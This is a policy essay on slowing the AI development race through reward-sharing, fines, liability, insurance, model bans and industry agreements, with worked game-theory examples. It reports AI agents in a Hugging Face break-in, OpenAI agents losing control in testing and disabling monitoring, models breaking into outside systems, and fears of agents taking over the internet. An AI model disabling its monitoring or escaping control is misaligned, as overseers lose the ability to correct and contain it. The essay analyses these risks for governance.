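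In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning favor spreading ownership before AI concentrates wealth, much as the United States helped veterans pay for education and buy homes after 1944. They suggest public funds that own shares in AI companies, and a basic allowance of computing power for every citizen.

Early ownership is probably easier to enforce than a windfall clause, since people who already own shares do not have to rely on the winner's generosity. But it doesn't necessarily slow the race, because an equal public stake in every developer works like a tax on the whole reward.

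### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had something like a windfall clause. In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors but remained under the control of the original nonprofit. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, as OpenAI (2019) explained in *OpenAI LP*. OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

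A cap like this can narrow the gap between winning and losing, because it takes money only from a company that does extremely well. But OpenAI's rivals had no cap. And the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would collect the profits above the cap, so it still had a reason to want the company to win.

In a May 2025 letter to employees, included in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman announced that OpenAI would remove its cap on investors' returns. He wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not with many great AGI companies. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. A cap on every developer would be most useful when there are many of them, because that is when they race. But a company that caps its investors' returns while its rivals do not will have trouble raising that much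 money, so OpenAI's decision is understandable.

OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years. It still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

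The change gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success, but the nonprofit gave up most of the windfall from AGI. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to $2 trillion in total, paid first. If OpenAI eventually had $10 trillion to pay out, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the old rules. With 26% of the shares, it now gets $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant brings. If OpenAI had only $1 trillion to pay out, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, and now it gets $260 billion.

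In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz compares OpenAI's restructuring to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half. He thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, defends the change in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the nonprofit now has a way to get major resources before AGI arrives.

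The nonprofit's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the public had no vote on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could speak for the public, and after talking to them OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control, but the cap was still removed. A windfall clause might be harder to undo, since the developer would need the agreement of a distributor it did not control.

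At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140 billion in shares and $27 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of what it held. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the last eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. It has said it will spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

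At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, although the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen as the company has sold new shares. The stake does not narrow the gap between winning and losing, because the Foundation gets the same share of OpenAI's value either way. The warrant narrows it slightly for the other shareholders, who give up extra shares only if they have done extremely well. But it also gives the Foundation, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices, another reason to want the company to become enormously valuable.

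### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

These pledges could do a lot of good, but they probably won't slow the race. The founders would keep a fifth of their wealth whether Anthropic won or lost. A founder who cared more about good causes than personal wealth might want to win just as badly, because a larger fortune would fund more good. Outside investors have promised nothing, and founders choose who receives their money. Unless the founders have already transferred the shares, probably nobody could make them pay.

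Anthropic also tries to limit investors' influence over its decisions. Under rules it published in 2023, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they don't get richer if it wins the race, whereas OpenAI's Foundation has almost all of its wealth in OpenAI. But the trust does nothing to share the reward, and a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

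The company's leaders once considered sharing the reward more widely. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes a 2021 memo, circulated among them, that proposed paying everyone who produces training data. According to the memo, without such payments AI companies would keep using the data and become less popular with the public. Paying out a fixed share of developers' revenue would also leave the ratio between the rewards for winning and losing unchanged.

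### Public stakes and taxes

OpenAI has offered to give some of its shares to the American public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI discussed donating a 1% to 5% stake to a public wealth fund, which would share the returns with citizens. By July 2026, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5%, according to Moon (2026). At their November valuations, 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $138 billion, or $400 for each American.

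President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic was staying out of OpenAI's plan at the time, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the worry that the government would have a conflict of interest. If it owned 5% of OpenAI, a safety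 rule that halved the company's value would cost the government about $31 billion.

A fund that owned an equal share of every developer would have no reason to prefer one winner over another, and the citizens it served would suffer in a catastrophe. If it had enough votes, it could tell all the developers to slow down. Sanders's half might be enough, but Altman's 5% would not be. That stake would only redistribute the reward, since it takes the same share from winners and losers. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a fund with a significant say in several competitors could run into antitrust law. A fund that owned only American companies might also still have reason to help them beat foreign ones.

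Ordinary company taxes also take roughly the same share from everyone, but a tax on very high profits would narrow the gap between winner and loser. During the Second World War, the United States taxed "excess" profits at up to 95%. A tax that followed the windfall clause's schedule but took 90% of profits above 1% of world output would take about $2.1 trillion from the winner that made $5 trillion. The winner's advantage over the loser that made $1 trillion would fall from $4 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

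A tax doesn't need the companies' consent, and governments already have the means to collect it. Huang and Manning point out that Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the money into a public fund. But an AI company, unlike an oil field, might move abroad. A high tax on profits could also speed up the race if developers could deduct the cost of computing. At a 90% rate, a dollar spent on chips would cost shareholders only 10 cents, so the winner might prefer to spend its profits on building a more powerful model. A windfall clause with a high enough rate would have the same problem.

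### Sharing with other countries

An American tax or public fund would leave out most of the people who share the danger. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the windfall clause better in this respect because it could pay people anywhere, while a national tax would mostly benefit the winner's own country.

A leading country could also share the benefits with countries that join a safety agreement and accept limits on their own AI development. It might offer them money, computing power or access to its best models. Stafford and Trager studied a similar bargain, in which a leader gives technology to a laggard in return for restraint.

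If a country has a 5% chance of winning a prize of 100 by trying to build AGI, its expected gain is 5, before subtracting the cost of trying. It would do better to accept a guaranteed 6 for staying out and following the rules. Unlike most of the promises above, this payment would directly narrow the gap, because it would go to countries that hadn't won. It would also reward them for being careful. But if ten countries each had to be paid 6, the leader would have to give up 60 of its 100. Countries that had never planned to build AGI might also threaten to build it to get paid.

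In July 2025 Trump ordered the government to promote exports of American chips and AI models, mainly to keep other countries from depending on rivals' technology. The policy does not require buyers to accept limits on developing dangerous AI.

An agreement between countries might make the leading American companies more willing to slow down together, since they would have less reason to fear that a foreign developer would overtake them. It would not directly stop them from racing one another.

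The leader could hold other countries to the bargain by cutting off any that broke the rules. Those countries would find it much harder to make the leader keep its promise once it had won. They could protect themselves by demanding part of the payment in advance, such as data centres on their own territory or shares in the developers. The leader would have difficulty taking back the data centres, but a country could also use them to train a dangerous model of its own.

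## Making the risk-taker pay

Sharing the reward leaves less to gain from hurrying. A law can also make hurrying itself costly. The government might act before any accident, through fines, compulsory insurance or the power to stop a developer from selling a model. After an accident, a court might order the developer to compensate the victims or give up its profits. In the suicide-region example, a catastrophe harms both players equally, so it doesn't discourage either from going first, but a penalty can be limited to the player that took the risk.

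### How large a penalty must be

In the two-developer example, A gains 16.5 by skipping precautions, whether or not B takes them. So an expected penalty above 16.5 makes taking precautions A's best choice, whatever B does. If B faces the same penalty, both take precautions and each expects 50.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If A is certain to be caught, a fine of 17 is enough. If the chance is 50%, the fine has to be more than 33, and if it is 10%, more than 165, which is larger than the prize. These figures assume A pays before the race ends. A fine charged afterwards has to be about a tenth larger, because when both developers skip precautions there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the fine from being collected.

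A developer that loses the race may also have no money to pay a penalty. The last two penalties in this table avoid that problem by taking only what A has won.

| Penalty if caught | Chance of being caught needed to make care the better choice |
|---|---|
| Fine of 20 | 83% |
| Fine of 100 | 17% |
| Fine of 330 | 5% |
| Loss of the whole prize | 37% |
| Loss of the part of the prize that came from skipping precautions | 92% |

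Courts that make a company give up the profits of a wrong usually try to take only what the wrong produced. That fits the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong, but it deters a developer from skipping safety precautions only if the developer is almost sure to be caught. Otherwise, the developer risks losing only the extra profit it made by skipping them, and it keeps that profit if it isn't caught.

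A real developer's chance of being caught may be low, since outsiders rarely know how long it tested a model. Independent auditors would raise that chance, which would allow smaller fines.

### The fines in current laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks. The EU has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

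The table compares the maximum fines with revenue of about $67 billion a year for Anthropic, $50 billion for OpenAI and $400 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Law | Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 24 minutes for a later violation | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
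| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days (about $2 billion) | 11 days ($1.5 billion) | 11 days ($12 billion) |

If the prize of 100 represents $1 trillion, which is less than either Anthropic or OpenAI was worth in November, the expected penalty for skipping precautions would have to exceed $165 billion to deter a developer. The EU's maximum for Anthropic is about 1% of that. Even if Anthropic were certain to be caught, a $2 billion fine would deter it only if the prize were worth less than about $12 billion, and a single fine under SB 53 would do so only if the prize were worth less than about $6 million. The EU also bases its fines on the previous year's revenue, which makes them smaller for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

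These fines may still be large enough to make developers publish a safety report on time, since delaying it does little to help them win the race. But SB 53 mainly punishes a developer for breaking its own safety plan, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less in the plan.

### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law can make risk-takers pay after the harm, by letting the people they injure sue them. A developer is liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A gives up 16.5 by taking precautions that would prevent an expected loss of 50 to outsiders, so by this test A is negligent if it skips them.

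A developer that skipped safety precautions could not excuse itself by saying that a rival skipped them too. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled against a tugboat company that had lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but Hand held that a whole industry could be careless.

Negligence is harder to prove when nobody knows which precautions work. A developer could run every standard test and still be reckless to build the model at all. Strict liability avoids this problem by making a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and argues that frontier AI should be treated in much the same way.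 A developer would then have a reason to look for precautions that no court had thought of, or to slow down.

Under either rule, the victims have to show that the developer's AI caused the harm. This was easy to show at Hugging Face, but it would be much harder if a terrorist used three companies' chatbots and a textbook to make a weapon.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability and deceiving consumers, and it wants damages, surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of having "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over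 Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

Florida is also suing Altman personally. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* explains that the state's consumer law can hold executives liable for deceptive practices they directed or knowingly allowed. Personal liability could matter more than the size of the fines, because executives decide how fast a company develops AI, while its shareholders pay the fines.

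Later in June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). Eight states filed separate suits on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

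California's suit, filed on 16 November, bears more directly on the race because it concerns how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. California calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community at large.

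Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its risky practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Hand's tugboat ruling suggests that pointing to other developers is a weak defence, though it is a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue.

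Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders but no money. An order binding all five companies would come close to a common rule, because none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it.

Lawsuits can cost a company far more than the fines above. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That is about 12 times the EU's maximum fine for OpenAI. But the settlement came years after 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and a race to AGI could be over in less than three years.

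Recovering profits also doesn't work well before a developer has made any. OpenAI is losing money, and by ordinary accounting Anthropic also made an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Developers are racing mostly for profit they hope to make later.

### Harm too large to compensate

No one can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the developers, the courts or the people who would sue. In the original example, making A liable for the full 1,000 that outsiders would lose would change nothing, because A already gets nothing in a catastrophe and would have nothing left to pay with.

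In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for this danger earlier. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the risk of catastrophe that the developer took. The Hugging Face break-in might count as such an accident.

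Suppose that skipping precautions also creates a 20% chance of a minor accident that costs outsiders 5. Ordinary damages would cost A an expected 1 (0.20 × 5), far too little to deter it. A also exposes outsiders to a 5% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 50. Because the minor accident happens only one time in five, the court would have to add 250 to the award to charge A for that expected loss. A's expected bill would then be 51 (0.20 × 255), well above 16.5.

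American courts could hardly award such a sum today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 50 times as large. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If one expert put it at 5% and another at 0.5%, the punitive damages could be 250 or 25.

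Developers might also respond by preventing only the minor accidents. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post about his proposal, Weil agreed that companies could eliminate these warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the minor accident is connected to the catastrophic risk. A company whose model deleted a customer's files might owe little extra, while one whose model escaped from a test would owe a great deal.

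### What insurers will cover

Even if a court awarded 255, A could not pay it. A has at most 100, and only if it wins the race, so its expected cost would be about 13 (0.20 × 0.665 × 100), less than the 16.5 it gains by skipping precautions.

In a talk at the Berkman Klein Center, Weil proposed compulsory insurance, with more cover required as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. An insurer that expected to pay out 51 on average for a careless developer would charge it at least 51, and would charge a careful one much less. The developer would then pay for the danger before any accident, and the insurer would have a reason to check the developer's precautions. Nuclear power in the United States works partly in this way. Reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, although the law also caps what they owe.

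Insurers are currently pulling back from covering AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is about two days of its present revenue. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, as EconoFact explains. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at once, so the losses might not average out as they do with car accidents.

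Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident would be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Developers would therefore have to stop if the law required them to insure fully against a catastrophe. Weil's version is more practical because they would have to insure only against the punitive damages after a smaller accident, but these could be enormous too.

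### Stopping a model

The government could also ban a developer from using or selling a model. A ban delays the developer, which matters more in a race than most fines do. In the two-developer example, skipping precautions gives A about the same advantage as a head start of four and a half months. Under the earlier assumptions about how much a delay hurts a developer, a ban of about four months would make taking precautions the better choice for A if it was sure to be caught. If A had a 50% chance of being caught, the ban would have to last about nine and a half months. The ban would also have to cover use inside the company, since A could otherwise use the banned model to build its next one.

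The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from its market. In June 2026 Anthropic asked the US Congress to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026).

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage than that, so the government would have had to persuade a court that a much worse incident was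 imminent.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, but it would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The evaluators would not need a licence, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

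The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) records that he also said the draft left out some of what the company wanted.

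Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, although an appeals panel upheld part of the government's action in September. An administration that could block models on its own might do so to punish a company it disliked. But requiring a court's approval would guard against this even if the threshold were lower and the list of harms to consider were less one-sided.

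### How far to rely on liability

Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. This is a negligence standard, which would hold developers liable in fewer cases than Weil's strict liability. Amodei also denies that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

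Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers three researchers who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. He would rely on it much more, arguing that it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. The government also doesn't have to know which precautions work, because developers who expect to pay for accidents will look for the best ones themselves.

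That is an advantage for accidents that courts can compensate. For a catastrophe, though, fines, insurance premiums and punitive damages all require someone to estimate the danger in advance, and regulators can at least act before the first accident. Amodei's combination therefore seems wiser than relying on either alone, although with a negligence standard and fines as low as today's, it would leave most of the hazard externality in place.

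The main argument against stronger liability is that it could delay valuable products as well as dangerous ones, because innovators would pay for the harm they cause but receive little of the benefit they create. CSIS argues that many businesses effectively cannot do anything they cannot insure, so a lack of insurance could keep them from using even fairly safe AI.

Heavy rules could also favour the largest companies. Google could pay for audits, lawyers and its own accidents more easily than a start-up. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small firms, and Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. But a firm below both limits could still build something dangerous, and would have less money to pay for the damage.

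Liability can also discourage developers from disclosing safety problems. California's suit uses OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including its disclosure that some of its agents had disabled monitoring. A rival that published less would have given the state less evidence. The government could lower penalties for incidents that developers report promptly and raise them for incidents they conceal. Similarly, American pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

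## Promises and agreements to be careful or slow down

Fines and lawsuits push developers to be careful whether they want to or not. Several developers say they want to be careful, so they could also promise, alone or together, to take precautions or slow down. A promise takes less time to make than a law, but a developer that keeps its promise gives up time or money that its rivals may not.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

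In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

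If B made this promise to A and kept it, A could take every precaution after reaching the trigger without fear of losing. But the promise would also make reaching the trigger first more valuable, since the race would end there. Developers might then take more care after the trigger but less before it.

OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and had the right values, and a company can nearly always find fault with a competitor's values. By 2026 the industry was arguably near the charter's trigger. Legg estimated a 50% chance of a minimal AGI by 2028, which is about what the charter describes, although his estimate covers all developers together.

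Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, OpenAI instead expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI could keep this promise and still be the first to build AGI.

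### Promises that depend on rivals

Most large developers have a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will apply to models that have them. In 2025 and 2026 several developers made these promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and would also have to announce the decision. Google DeepMind wrote in the same year that its use of its safety measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

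Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. Time magazine reported that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and said instead that it would delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

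These changes are a retreat, but a conditional commitment can sometimes work better than an unconditional one. Suppose B promises to be careful whatever A does. A then skips precautions and expects 66.5. Now suppose B promises to do whatever A does. A then expects 50 if both are careful and 45 if neither is, so A does best to be careful.

This works only if B has at least a 77% chance of noticing and responding before A has gained its advantage. Otherwise, A will take the gamble. OpenAI's clause is a poor threat by this standard, because it applies when a rival releases a risky system. A rival that used such a system only internally, to speed up its research, would not trigger the clause.

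A developer can also promise to do more if others do. Hassabis loosely promised this in January when he said he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Such a promise doesn't require a developer to do anything until somebody finds a way for all of them to pause at the same time.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to change its rivals' behaviour through its "race to the top", in which competition for staff leads them to copy its responsible practices. In his November essay, Amodei says this does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He thinks competition for customers and good publicity can sometimes have the same effect as competition for staff, and that rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that a company in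 the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to pursue its "race to the top", which encourages other companies to do both. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, so spreading them is a weak reason to speed up the race. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, so Anthropic may not need the lead. Mowshowitz also suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they want a job at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down about what attracts staff.

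Amodei's best evidence is probably what happened to his proposal for outside evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), published the day Anthropic made its commitment, reported that Altman had already promised to match it. But evaluators take little of a developer's time. Rivals have much less reason to copy a precaution that would delay them, and the leading developers all weakened their pledges to pause, which were their most demanding promises.

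*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, three developers each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one developer cuts its share and if a common rule makes all three make the same cut.

| New research share | Rivals' share if only one developer cuts | Chance of catastrophe if only one cuts | Chance of catastrophe if all three cut |
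|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The common rule would set a share of 0.06%. A developer that adopted this share on its own would achieve only 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring, and most of that would come from its own models being less dangerous. By the model's formulas, the risk would fall to about 61% even if rivals carried on as before. The developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

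If one of the three developers slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business a losing developer would keep. If it is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so their speed does not change. Nobody knows the ratio for real companies, so a developer that slows down cannot count on the others to follow.

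### The agreements of autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei tried to go beyond what one company can do, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak models of the time.

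His plan had three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step by itself, and Anthropic committed to it at once.

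*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other main developers replied within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

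On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each of them agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
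2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Internal teams are not much use if executives ignore them, so the outside auditor and the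 board committee could matter more than the other two layers.

In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in one outcome he described, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Developers that think a rival might do this have a strong reason to want an agreement, and an equally strong reason to race if they can't get one.

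The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not sign this one, and neither did the United States or China.

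Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November, proposed turning promises into law. Lifland quotes its main provisions. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the developer used it only internally. The law would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could make much longer.

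This is much stricter than the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing Congress. Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Anthropic adopted the 14-day waiting period and the six-week delay in training its next model without waiting for Congress. Lifland expects these steps to slow AI only slightly, but he values the waiting period partly as practice.

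OpenAI also says it wants shared limits. ABC News reported that in September Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and on 30 November Altman and Brockman called for common limits on how capable AI may become. But the company had earlier tried to weaken state proposals for compulsory audits, which is a reason to judge it by which bills it supports.

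### Audits without a speed limit

Audits could make AI safer even if they do not slow anyone down, because they might lead developers to do more safety research or help them do it better. Gan uses his model to estimate how much this could achieve while the race continues.

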